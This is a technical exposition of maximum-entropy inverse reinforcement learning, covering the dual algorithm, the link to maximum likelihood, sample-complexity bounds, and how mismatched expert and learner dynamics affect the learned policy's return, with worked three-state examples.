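How much entropy affects the learned policy depends on what the learner must match. If the learner must match the expert's state-action occupancy, entropy has no effect, because that occupancy determines the expert's policy in every state the expert visits.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for the reward $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Under this reward every state has soft value zero, because the probabilities sum to 1 and $\log 1=0$. Inverse reinforcement learning over such rewards is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. The resulting reward contains information about what the expert did but not about where the actions lead.

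If the learner matches only states, maximizing entropy determines how it chooses between actions that have the same effect. In the absorbing state $s_1$ of the three-state environment, it takes each of the two actions with probability $1/2$, even if the expert always takes $a_1$. This does not lower the learner's true return if the true reward depends only on the state.

A learner can match the expert's average features and still behave very differently. Suppose an agent chooses once among three outcomes, whose single feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. The expert always picks the middle one, so the average feature is 1. Choosing uniformly at random also gives an average of 1 and has the highest possible entropy, so the learner chooses uniformly. For any reward proportional to the feature, the learner and the expert get the same average reward. But if the reward is 1 for the middle outcome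 and 0 for the others, the expert gets 1 and the learner gets 1/3 on average.

The guarantee on return therefore comes entirely from matching the expert's behaviour. Entropy only breaks ties between policies that have equal returns under every reward in the class.

### A concave problem

The problem is awkward to solve directly for the policy, because the average of two policies that match the expert may not match. Suppose an agent can reach a goal through $x$ or through $y$. Policy A goes to $x$ and takes the right action there, but would take the wrong one in $y$. Policy B is the same with $x$ and $y$ swapped. Both always reach the goal. If we average their action probabilities, the agent goes to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability and then takes the right action only half the time. Gleave and Toyer note that the problem is not convex in general.

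Averaging occupancies avoids this. The average of the occupancies of A and B belongs to a policy that goes to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability and then always takes the right action. Written in terms of $\rho(s,a)$, with $\rho(s)=\sum_a\rho(s,a)$, the problem is to maximise

$$H(\rho)=-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\log\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho(s)}$$

subject to the Bellman flow constraints and $\rho(s)=\rho^E(s)$. All the constraints are linear.

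The objective is concave, as Neu and colleagues showed. A short proof uses the log-sum inequality, which holds for any non-negative numbers $u_1,u_2$ and positive numbers $v_1,v_2$:

$$(u_1+u_2)\log\frac{u_1+u_2}{v_1+v_2}\le u_1\log\frac{u_1}{v_1}+u_2\log\frac{u_2}{v_2}.$$

Take two occupancies $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ and a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Set $u_1=\lambda\rho_1(s,a)$, $v_1=\lambda\rho_1(s)$, $u_2=(1-\lambda)\rho_2(s,a)$ and $v_2=(1-\lambda)\rho_2(s)$. Summing over states and actions and reversing the sign gives

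$$H(\lambda\rho_1+(1-\lambda)\rho_2)\ge\lambda H(\rho_1)+(1-\lambda)H(\rho_2).$$

If only one of the policies visits a state, that state contributes equally to both sides. For intuition, suppose someone secretly tosses a coin before the start to decide which of two policies to follow. The averaged occupancy belongs to a single policy that makes the same choices on average but ignores the coin. Its actions are at least as hard to predict as that person's would be if we had seen the coin toss.

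The inequality is strict unless $u_1/v_1=u_2/v_2$, that is, unless both policies give the action the same probability. This makes the solution unique. If two policies both reached the maximum, they would agree in every state that both visit. They start in the same states, so they act alike there, reach the same next states, act alike in those, and so on.

A solution also exists, because the expert's own policy satisfies the constraints and the set of occupancies is closed and bounded. There may be no matching policy if the expert and learner have different dynamics.

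### Multipliers as rewards

Attach a Lagrange multiplier $\theta(s)$ to the matching constraint for each state:

$$L(\pi,\theta)=H(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\theta(s)\big(\rho_M^\pi(s)-\rho^E(s)\big).$$

The terms of $L$ that depend on $\pi$ add up to the entropy-regularised return for the reward $\theta$ at temperature 1. For fixed $\theta$, the policy $\pi_\theta$ that maximises $L$ is therefore the soft-optimal policy of $M$ for that reward.

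The soft Bellman equations, with $\theta$ in place of the reward, give its action probabilities in terms of the soft values $V_\theta$ and $Q_\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-V_\theta(s)\big),\qquad Q_\theta(s,a)=\theta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V_\theta(s').$$

If the learner matches features instead of states, there is one multiplier per feature, and the reward is the weighted sum $\theta\cdot\phi(s)$.

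In the example with three outcomes, suppose the expert's average is 1.5 instead of 1. The probabilities are proportional to $1$, $e^\theta$ and $e^{2\theta}$, and their average matches the expert's when $\theta\approx0.83$, which gives probabilities of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62. The multiplier $\theta$ is also the rate at which the highest attainable entropy falls as the required average rises, so raising the average by 0.01 would lower that entropy by about 0.008. In this framework, a large reward marks something the learner would do less often if it acted at random.

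### The dual and the algorithm

Maximising the Lagrangian over policies gives the dual function

$$g(\theta)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\theta)=\mathbb E_{s_0\sim P_0}[V_\theta(s_0)]-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\theta(s)\rho^E(s).$$

For a policy that matches the expert, the penalty terms are zero and $L(\pi,\theta)=H(\pi)$. So for every $\theta$, $g(\theta)$ is an upper bound on the entropy of every matching policy. The dual problem is to find the lowest such bound. It is convex because $g$ is a maximum of functions that are linear in $\theta$.

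For the gradient, differentiate the log-sum-exp in the soft Bellman equations. Its derivative is an average weighted by the action probabilities, so

$$\frac{\partial V_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta(x)}=\mathbf 1[s=x]+\gamma\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\frac{\partial V_\theta(s')}{\partial\theta(x)}.$$

The expected discounted number of visits to $x$, starting from $s$, satisfies the same recursion. Averaging over starting states gives

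$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta(s)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\rho_M^{\pi_\theta}(s)-\rho^E(s)\big),$$

which is the learner's occupancy minus the expert's. If the gradient is zero, $\pi_\theta$ matches the expert and its entropy equals the upper bound $g(\theta)$, so it solves the original problem.

The algorithm is gradient descent on $g$:

1. Start from any reward $\theta$, for example zero everywhere.
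2. Run soft value iteration in $M$ to find $\pi_\theta$.
3. Compute the occupancy of $\pi_\theta$ in $M$ from the flow constraints.
4. Subtract $\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\big(\rho_M^{\pi_\theta}(s)-\rho^E(s)\big)$ from each $\theta(s)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the two occupancies are close enough.

Each update raises the reward of states the learner visits too rarely and lowers the reward of states it visits too often.

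In the three-state environment with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\gamma=1/2$, an expert who is soft-optimal for the rewards 0, 1 and −1 takes $a_1$ in $s_0$ with probability 0.881. Given this expert and step size 1, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

| Updates | $\theta(s_1)$ | $\theta(s_2)$ | Learner's probability of $a_1$ | Learner's occupancy of $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
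| 1 | 0.381 | −0.381 | 0.682 | 0.341 |
| 2 | 0.580 | −0.580 | 0.761 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.833 | −0.833 | 0.841 | 0.421 |
| 10 | 0.954 | −0.954 | 0.871 | 0.435 |
| Limit | 1 | −1 | 0.881 | 0.440 |

The algorithm recovers the true reward here only because it started from zero. The updates never change $\theta(s_0)$ or the sum $\theta(s_1)+\theta(s_2)$. If it had started from 5, 3 and 3, it would have ended at 5, 4 and 2, which produce the same policy as the true reward.

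Step 2 takes the most computation in large problems. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a single improvement of the current policy, then updates the reward using one trajectory from the expert and one from the learner. For this to be stable, the policy has to adapt faster than the reward. The paper proves that the number of updates needed to get close to a stationary point grows as the inverse square of the desired accuracy, even for nonlinear rewards. With linear rewards, a stationary point is a global optimum.

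Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, object that this guarantee assumes accurate soft $Q$-values, which are usually unavailable in practice. They drop that assumption and prove convergence to a global optimum when the reward is a very wide two-layer neural network. However, their guaranteed rate is much slower, with the number of steps growing as the inverse eighth power of the allowed error.

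Minimising over rewards while maximising over policies is also the basis of Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note.

### An expert who never randomises

The derivation assumed that some finite $\theta$ makes the gradient zero. Suppose instead that the expert always takes $a_1$ in $s_0$, in the same environment with $\varepsilon=0$. The constrained problem still has a solution: take $a_1$ with certainty in $s_0$ and choose between the two actions in $s_1$ with equal probability. This policy has causal entropy $\log2$, all of it from the choice in $s_1$.

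Now look for the reward. Let $D=\theta(s_1)-\theta(s_2)$. The soft-optimal probability of $a_1$ is $1/(1+e^{-D})$, which is below 1 for every finite $D$. The dual function simplifies to

$$g(D)=\log2+\log(1+e^{-D}).$$

The upper bound falls towards $\log 2$ as $D$ grows but never reaches it. Its infimum therefore equals the highest entropy, so there is no duality gap, but no reward attains the infimum. The expert's behaviour is only a limit of soft policies as the difference between the rewards grows.

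In this case, the reward difference grows without bound. With step size 1, it is roughly $\log 2k$ after $k$ updates. After 1,000 updates it is 7.6, and the learner still takes the wrong action about once in 2,000 attempts. Halving that error rate takes another 1,000 updates.

The duality gap is always zero. The set of occupancies is convex, closed and bounded, and the Lagrangian is concave in the occupancy and linear in $\theta$, so by Sion's minimax theorem the order of maximising and minimising doesn't matter. However, optimal multipliers may not exist.

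A finite reward exists exactly when the expert's occupancy is not on the boundary of the set of occupancies that policies can produce in $M$. A soft-optimal policy gives every action positive probability, so its occupancy is never on that boundary. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a related result, that all soft-optimal policies in a given environment assign zero probability to exactly the same trajectories.

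An expert can be on the boundary even if it visits every state. If the expert always takes $a_1$ in the environment with $\varepsilon=0.2$, and the learner acts there too, the occupancies of the three states are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. No policy can visit $s_1$ more often, so an exact match again needs an infinite reward difference. A deterministic expert can also be off the boundary. For the expert who always picks the middle of three outcomes, $\theta=0$ matches the average feature exactly.

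This affects how to read Viano and colleagues, whose main setting has a hard-optimal expert. They write the learner's policy as soft-optimal for a particular reward vector, but in their three-state example no such finite vector exists, so the notation must refer to a limit. The policy that solves the constrained problem is still well defined.

In practice, one can stop early or cap the size of the reward. If $D$ is capped at 4, the learner takes $a_1$ with probability 0.982 and earns 0.964, while the expert earns 1.

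### Predicting the expert

One reason to choose the most random policy comes from treating imitation as prediction. A forecaster states a probability for each action before the expert acts, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the action the expert takes. Gleave and Toyer mention a general result that the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected loss over all true distributions consistent with the data.

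The soft Bellman equations give a short proof for policies. Suppose the forecaster uses $\pi_\theta$ and the expert follows some policy $\pi$ in $M$. Since $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=V_\theta(s)-Q_\theta(s,a)$, the expected discounted loss is

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\big(V_\theta(s_t)-\theta(s_t)-\gamma V_\theta(s_{t+1})\big)\;\middle|\;\pi,M\right]=\mathbb E_{s_0\sim P_0}[V_\theta(s_0)]-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\theta(s)\rho_M^\pi(s).$$

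All the values except the first cancel. If $\pi$ has the required occupancy, the right side is $g(\theta)$. The forecaster's loss is therefore the same whichever matching policy the expert follows.

When $\theta$ minimises $g$, this amount equals the highest entropy of any matching policy. No other forecast has a lower worst-case expected loss, because the expert might be following the maximum-entropy policy, and the expected loss in predicting any policy is at least that policy's entropy. If no finite $\theta$ minimises $g$, the result holds in the limit.

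In the example with three outcomes and an average of 1, the uniform forecast always has a log loss of $\log3\approx1.10$. A forecast that gives probability 0.9 to the middle outcome and 0.05 to each of the others has a loss of only 0.11 if the expert always picks the middle, but 3.00 if the expert tosses a coin to choose between the extremes. Both experts have the same average feature.

This justifies the method as a cautious way to predict. It says nothing about how well the learner performs the task.

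The same calculation links the method to maximum likelihood. Let $\pi$ be the true expert policy. Its occupancy is $\rho^E$ by definition, so for every $\theta$

$$g(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;\middle|\;\pi^E,M\right].$$

Minimising the dual is therefore the same as choosing the reward whose soft-optimal policy gives the expert's actions the highest expected discounted log-likelihood. Gleave and Toyer show this for tasks of fixed length by comparing the gradients, and Zeng and colleagues prove it for the discounted problem with linear rewards. The theorem by Zeng and colleagues sets the maximum log-likelihood equal to the maximum entropy, although by their definitions it should equal minus the maximum entropy.

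The likelihood view extends to nonlinear rewards. Gleave and Toyer say that feature matching no longer justifies the method for such rewards, but that the method still appears to work well.

The cancellation holds only if the expert's next states follow the dynamics used in the learner's soft Bellman equations. If the demonstrations come from an environment with different dynamics, matching the expert's behaviour and maximizing likelihood are no longer the same problem.

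### When the data are finite

With finitely many demonstrations, the two objectives can differ even in a single environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out the difference for tasks with a fixed number of steps $K$, no discounting, and any temperature $\beta$. For a reward $r$, let $V_t$ be the soft value at step $t$, $\pi_r$ the soft-optimal policy, and $J^*(r)$ the expected value of $V_1$ at the start. The definition of the policy gives

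$$-\beta\log\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t)=V_t(s_t)-r_t(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb E[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s_t,a_t].$$

Add and subtract $V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$, the value of the state that actually came next, and sum over the steps. The values cancel in pairs, which leaves

$$\underbrace{-\beta\sum_{t=1}^K\log\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t)}_{\text{likelihood loss}}=\underbrace{J^*(r)-\sum_{t=1}^K r_t(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{matching loss}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\delta_t}_{\text{luck}}.$$

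The correction term for $t\ge1$ is

$$\delta_t=V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-\mathbb E[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s_t,a_t],$$

and $\delta_0=V_1(s_1)-J^*(r)$ does the same for the starting state. Each $\delta_t$ measures how much better the next state turned out than one would expect after the action.

Luck averages to zero under any policy, so the likelihood loss and the matching loss agree with unlimited data. If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, every $\delta_t$ is zero and the two losses agree on any data set. With finite data and a random starting state or random transitions, they can lead to different rewards.

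For example, suppose the expert and learner both act in the three-state environment with $\varepsilon=0.2$, and the expert takes $a_1$ in eight of ten demonstrations. On average, 6.4 of those eight would reach $s_1$, but suppose only five do.

Maximum likelihood finds a reward that makes $a_1$ 80% likely. The log-odds of $a_1$ are $0.8D$, so $D=1.73$. Matching finds a reward under which the learner reaches $s_1$ half the time. Since $a_1$ succeeds with probability 0.8, the learner must choose it with probability 0.625, which gives $D=0.64$. With matching, the expert's bad luck makes its preference for $s_1$ appear weaker.

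Good luck in the demonstrations, by contrast, can make the estimated occupancy impossible to match even when the expert's true occupancy can be matched. If all eight attempts had succeeded, the learner would have to take $a_1$ with certainty to match them, so $D$ would be infinite. If nine of ten demonstrations had ended in $s_1$, no policy could have matched them, because even always taking $a_1$ succeeds only 80% of the time.

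Maximum likelihood makes better use of the data here, but it can be harder to compute. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the matching loss is always convex in the reward, while the likelihood loss may not be when transitions are random. Their counterexample has two steps, two states, two actions and a single demonstration. The likelihood loss is 1.29 at one reward and 1.48 at another, but 1.64 halfway between them, so a descent algorithm might not reach the lowest loss. They leave open whether any method for random transitions can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable.

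### How fast the error falls

To determine how many demonstrations the matching learner needs, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories in the same environment. The starting and transition probabilities cancel, so this divergence equals the sum of the divergences between their action choices along the expert's path.

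They assume a reward that is a weighted sum of $m$ features, with a limit on the size of the weights, and demonstrations that are independent of one another. Let $P^\pi$ be the distribution over trajectories under $\pi$, $\hat\pi$ the policy learned from $n$ demonstrations, and $\pi_\star$ the policy that unlimited data would give. For large enough $n$, with probability at least $1-p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^E}\|P^{\hat\pi})\le\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^E}\|P^{\pi_\star})+\frac{C}{\beta}\left[\frac{m_\star\log(1/p)}{n}+\frac{B^2\log^2(1/p)}{\lambda n^2}\right].$$

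Here $C$ is a constant, $B$ is an upper bound on the total features of a trajectory, and $\lambda$ is the smallest curvature of the dual at the best weights. The effective dimension $m_\star$ measures the variation in the expert's features relative to that curvature. For large $n$, the excess divergence falls as $1/n$.

Finite data change the dual only through the expert's average features, whose error is of order $1/\sqrt n$. This error moves the minimum by a distance of the same order. The dual is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so the resulting loss is of order $1/n$. A rigorous proof must also show that the curvature doesn't change too quickly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this by bounding the third derivative of the dual by a multiple of the second. The multiple is proportional to $1/\beta$, so the argument depends on the entropy term.

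If some reward in the class fits the expert exactly and the dynamics are deterministic, $m_\star=\beta m$ and the bound is of order $m/n$. They also prove that no estimator can do better than order $\beta m/n$ for the squared error in the weights, again measured relative to the curvature. The rate is therefore the best possible in this case, up to logarithmic factors.

Random transitions add variance due to luck. In the three-state environment with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\beta=1$, an expert who is soft-optimal for rewards of 1 and −1 takes $a_1$ with probability 0.832. There is one identifiable parameter, $D$, but the effective dimension is 2.49, of which 1 comes from the expert's choices and 1.49 from luck in the transitions. By classical large-sample theory, matching needs about two and a half times as many demonstrations as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy.

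The bound also holds when no reward in the class fits the expert. The first term on the right is then positive, and more data does not reduce it. The learner approaches $\pi_\star$, the soft-optimal policy in the class whose trajectories are closest to the expert's in this divergence. In the example with three outcomes and an expert who always picks the middle one, $\pi_\star$ is uniform and the divergence is $\log3$. The learner still matches the average feature, as it will whenever the best weights are within the size limit.

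No reward fits a deterministic expert on the boundary either, because that would require infinite weights, which the limit on the weights excludes. If $D$ cannot exceed 4 in the environment with $\varepsilon=0$, the remaining divergence is only 0.018. But the curvature there is also 0.018, compared with 0.105 for the soft expert who takes $a_1$ with probability 0.881. The bound applies only after a minimum number of demonstrations, which grows as the curvature shrinks, so the theorem is least informative for nearly deterministic experts. A version of the theorem without this minimum has larger constants, which grow with the permitted size of the reward.

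Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning bounded the excess loss by a term of order $1/\sqrt n$ that also grew with the square of the number of steps. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 10,000 would shrink such a bound by a factor of 10, and a $1/n$ bound by a factor of 100. Earlier results on recovering the reward weights also required the data to cover all states, and most applied only to finite state and action spaces. Behavioural cloning already had a $1/n$ rate, for a related measure of distance between trajectories. Which method needs fewer demonstrations therefore depends largely on whether a few reward features or a few policy features describe the expert better.

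The improvement is smaller for return. By Pinsker's inequality, the returns of two policies differ by at most the range of possible returns times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a divergence of order $1/n$ guarantees a return gap of order $1/\sqrt n$. If the true reward is in the class, feature matching gives the same order directly, because the learner reproduces the average features in the demonstrations, which differ from the expert's true averages by order $1/\sqrt n$. This holds even when the expert is not soft-optimal for any reward in the class.

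## Which environment each policy is optimal in

Phrases such as "the optimal policy" and "the learner's return" become ambiguous when there are two environments, so for each policy we need to know which environment it is optimal in, which it runs in, and which we score it in.

A policy is optimal in an environment only for a particular reward and temperature. In the three-state example, the soft-optimal policy of the expert environment is also soft-optimal in the learner environment, but for smaller rewards. The two environments differ only in the probability $\varepsilon$ that action $a_1$ accidentally leads to the bad state $s_2$ instead of the good state $s_1$. For the expert $\varepsilon=0.2$, and for the learner $\varepsilon=0$. Action $a_2$ always leads to $s_2$.

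The environment a policy runs in determines which states it visits, and therefore what there is to match. We score the policy in the environment where its true return matters. At $\beta=1$, the policy that is soft-optimal in the expert environment has a return of 0.331 in that environment and 0.664 in the learner environment.

### Where the model can be wrong

The expert may have acted in a different environment from the learner's. Even two robots of the same make may have different dynamics because of mechanical faults, battery charge, load or surface friction (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Learning from Observation*). The learner has a correct model of its own environment, where it has to perform. Burnwal and colleagues put experts with a different body in a separate class. The distance $d$ does not apply to these experts, because their states and actions also differ from the learner's.

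The learner may instead train in an inaccurate simulator. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that receives demonstrations from the real environment, trains only in the simulator and must then perform in the real one.

The expert may also have false beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the usual assumption that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will do. If those beliefs are wrong, the expert's policy is optimal in the environment the expert imagines but is carried out in the real one. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the example of a driver who skids on an icy road.

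| Kind of error | Expert's policy is optimal in | Expert runs in | Learner trains in | We score the learner in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | shared environment | shared environment | shared environment | shared environment |
| Expert acted elsewhere | expert environment | expert environment | learner environment | learner environment |
| Inaccurate simulator | real environment | real environment | simulator | real environment |
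| False beliefs | imagined environment | real environment | real environment | real environment |

The 2022 paper sorts nine earlier imitation methods by which environments they assume have the same dynamics. Four assume that the dynamics are the same in the expert's environment, in training and in deployment. Two allow the expert's environment to differ from the learner's, two allow the simulator to differ from reality, and one allows the environment to change after training. A guarantee for one of these settings may not hold in another.

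For example, suppose an expert always takes $a_1$ in the environment with $\varepsilon=0.2$, and a learner matches the expert's state visits in the environment with $\varepsilon=0$. The learner will take $a_1$ with probability 0.8, as shown below. If it is deployed in the environment without accidents, it earns 0.6. If that environment was only a poor simulator of the one with accidents, the learner is deployed where $\varepsilon=0.2$. There it chooses $a_2$ a fifth of the time and also has accidents when it chooses $a_1$, so it reaches $s_1$ with probability only $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ and earns 0.28, compared with the expert's 0.6 in the same environment.

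Behavioural cloning would avoid this loss because it doesn't use the simulator. A perfect copy of the expert would earn 0.6 in the real environment. The 2022 paper rules out behavioural cloning by assuming that the demonstrations contain only states.

A learner can also have the right dynamics but be unable to represent the expert's policy. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, argue that such a learner has to make some mistakes, and must interact with the environment to find out which ones are serious.

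### Learning with and without mismatch

The 2020 paper by Viano and colleagues is about learning from an expert that acted in a different environment from the learner's. The expert knows the true reward and is hard-optimal in whichever environment it acts. Let $\pi^*_E$ be its policy in the expert environment $M^E$ and $\pi^*_L$ its policy in the learner environment $M^L$. The learner knows $M^L$ except for the reward, and knows nothing about the expert's dynamics $T^E$. It receives the expert's exact state occupancy, so there is no sampling error, and it solves the maximum-entropy matching problem in $M^L$.

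The paper compares two versions of this learner:

- The policy learned without mismatch, $\pi_1$, comes from an expert who acted in $M^L$. It has the highest causal entropy among policies with $\rho_{M^L}^{\pi}=\rho_{M^L}^{\pi^*_L}$.
- The policy learned with mismatch, $\pi_2$, comes from an expert who acted in $M^E$. It has the highest causal entropy among policies with $\rho_{M^L}^{\pi}=\rho_{M^E}^{\pi^*_E}$.

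Both policies are soft-optimal in $M^L$, each for its own fitted reward, or are limits of such policies if no finite reward fits. In the paper's notation, these rewards have parameters $\theta_L$ and $\theta_E$. The reward with parameters $\theta_E$ is the one that makes a soft-optimal learner in $M^L$ visit each state as often as the expert did in $M^E$. Despite the subscript, it is not the expert's own reward.

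The performance gap is the difference between their true returns in the learner environment:

$$G=V_{M^L}^{\pi_1}-V_{M^L}^{\pi_2}.$$

The two learners use the same algorithm in the same environment, where we score them under the same reward. Each imitates an expert that is optimal for that reward in the expert's own environment. Only the experts' dynamics differ, so any gap between the learners' scores must come from that difference. Different dynamics can make a different policy optimal for the expert and can change which states a given policy visits.

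Both returns simplify if exact matching is possible. Return is linear in state occupancy, and the true reward depends only on the state, so each learner earns exactly what its expert earned:

$$G=V_{M^L}^{\pi^*_L}-V_{M^E}^{\pi^*_E}.$$

The gap is therefore the difference between the best returns available in the two environments. It cannot be negative, because $\pi_2$ runs in $M^L$ and cannot achieve a higher return than the best policy there. So if the expert's environment allows a higher return than the learner's, no learner can match the expert exactly.

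### Other benchmarks

One could instead compare the learner's return with the expert's return in the expert environment. $\pi_2$ always meets this benchmark, because matching guarantees exactly that return. But the benchmark would not show whether a higher return is available in the learner environment.

Learners often fall short of the expert even when the dynamics are identical. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, tested a state-only version of generative adversarial imitation learning on four simulated walking and running tasks. With no mismatch, it earned between 58% and 80% of the expert's return. A similar shortfall in a test with mismatch would therefore not show that the mismatch caused it. Comparison with $\pi_1$ avoids this problem.

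The true optimum of the learner environment, $\pi^*_L$, is a stricter benchmark. In the theory with a hard-optimal expert, $\pi_1$ matches the state visits of $\pi^*_L$ and so earns the same reward. With a soft-optimal expert, $\pi_1$ usually earns less, and the gap includes the reward lost to softness as well as the effect of the dynamics.

In their grid experiments, Viano and colleagues use this optimum as an "ideal baseline". They add random jumps to an otherwise deterministic grid and vary the jump rate for the expert and for the learner. When the two rates are equal, the standard learner is $\pi_1$. If they raise the expert's rate and keep the learner's fixed, the standard learner's return falls below the baseline.

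### Copying and matching a hard-optimal expert

A learner could also copy the expert's actions directly. In the three-state example, again with $\gamma=1/2$, the expert always takes $a_1$ in $s_0$. A learner that copies this always reaches $s_1$ and gets a return of 1.0, the highest possible.

Matching does worse. The expert's occupancies of $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the last of these comes entirely from accidents. In the learner environment there are no accidents, so the only way to reach $s_2$ is to choose $a_2$. If the learner takes $a_1$ with probability $p$, its occupancy of $s_1$ is $p/2$. Setting this equal to 0.4 gives $p=0.8$. The learner then earns

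$$V_{M^L}^{\pi_2}=0.8\times1+0.2\times(-1)=0.6.$$

The learner chooses actions that reproduce outcomes the expert reached only by accident. Without the mismatch, it would have learned to take $a_1$ every time and earned 1.0, so the performance gap is 0.4.

This loss comes from the constraint, not from entropy. The constraint alone fixes $p$ at 0.8, so any other method that matches the state occupancy exactly would choose the same $p$.

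The fitted reward is also misleading. For the learner to take $a_1$ with probability 0.8, the reward must be $\log4\approx1.39$ higher in $s_1$ than in $s_2$. The true difference is 2, and without mismatch the fitted difference would be infinite. The accidents make the expert appear to prefer $s_1$ moderately.

The error grows with the accident rate. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the expert still always takes $a_1$, because $a_2$ never reaches $s_1$. A learner that copies the expert earns 1.0, but the matching learner takes $a_1$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and earns $1-2\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the matching learner takes each action half the time, and the fitted reward is the same in both states. At $\varepsilon=0.8$, it takes $a_1$ a fifth of the time, earns −0.6 and infers that the expert preferred $s_2$, although the expert always tried to reach $s_1$.

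State visits alone don't distinguish accidents from choices. An expert who acted without accidents and deliberately took $a_2$ one time in five would produce the same state visits as the expert with $\varepsilon=0.2$. A record of actions would distinguish them. Expert actions can be useful even when the dynamics differ. In this example the actions have different effects in the two environments, but $a_1$ is still the better one, and copying it is ideal. Gangwani and Peng say that expert actions are "not quite useful" when the dynamics differ, because the same action leads to different next states, but this is too strong as a general claim.

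### Copying and matching a soft-optimal expert

Now suppose the expert is soft-optimal at $\beta=1$ for the true reward in whichever environment it acts. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of expert.

In the expert environment, this expert takes $a_1$ with probability 0.832. A learner that copies this policy earns $2\times0.832-1\approx0.664$. The expert reaches $s_1$ with probability only $0.8\times0.832\approx0.666$, so a learner that matches this probability takes $a_1$ with probability 0.666 and earns 0.331. If the expert had acted in the learner environment, it would have taken $a_1$ with probability 0.881, and the learner would have recovered the same policy and earned 0.762.

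| Policy, scored in the learner environment | Probability of $a_1$, hard-optimal expert | Return, hard-optimal expert | Probability of $a_1$, soft-optimal expert | Return, soft-optimal expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Learned without mismatch, $\pi_1$ | 1 | 1.0 | 0.881 | 0.762 |
| Copy of the expert's actions | 1 | 1.0 | 0.832 | 0.664 |
| Learned with mismatch, $\pi_2$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.666 | 0.331 |

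The performance gap for the soft-optimal expert is 0.430, close to the 0.4 for the hard-optimal one, but it has two causes. Because $a_1$ is less reliable in the expert environment, the expert chooses it less often, and a learner that copies the expert loses 0.098 compared with $\pi_1$. Matching loses another 0.333 because the learner deliberately reproduces outcomes that the expert reached by accident. With a hard-optimal expert, only the second cause contributes to the gap, since the best action is the same in both environments.

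In general, let $\pi^E$ be the policy that the expert follows in $M^E$, and $\pi_1$ the policy learned from the same kind of expert without mismatch. If exact matching is possible, we can split the gap as follows:

$$G=\underbrace{V_{M^L}^{\pi_1}-V_{M^L}^{\pi^E}}_{\text{loss from copying}}+\underbrace{V_{M^L}^{\pi^E}-V_{M^E}^{\pi^E}}_{\text{extra loss from matching}}.$$

The second difference is between what the same policy earns in two environments. Copying beats matching if and only if the expert's policy earns more in the learner environment than in the expert's. It does in the example, because the learner environment has no accidents.

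### When copying fails and matching succeeds

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that an expert's optimal policy may not be optimal for an agent with different dynamics. In an extreme case, the expert's controls are the reverse of the learner's. The learner environment is still the one without accidents, but in the expert environment $a_2$ leads to $s_1$ and $a_1$ leads to $s_2$. The hard-optimal expert always takes $a_2$, reaches $s_1$ and earns 1.

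A learner that copies the expert takes $a_2$, ends up in $s_2$ and earns −1, the lowest return possible. A learner that matches state visits takes $a_1$ and earns 1, because the expert always went to $s_1$ and only $a_1$ leads there in the learner's environment. In the split above, copying loses 2 and matching recovers all of it, so the performance gap is zero. The size of the mismatch alone therefore does not determine the loss, since the distance between the dynamics here is $d=2$, the largest possible, whereas in the example with accidents $d=0.4$ produced a gap of 0.4.

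Swapping the controls has a similar effect when the expert is soft-optimal. The expert takes $a_2$ with probability 0.881, so a copy of its policy earns −0.762, while a matching learner earns 0.762, the same as it would without the mismatch.

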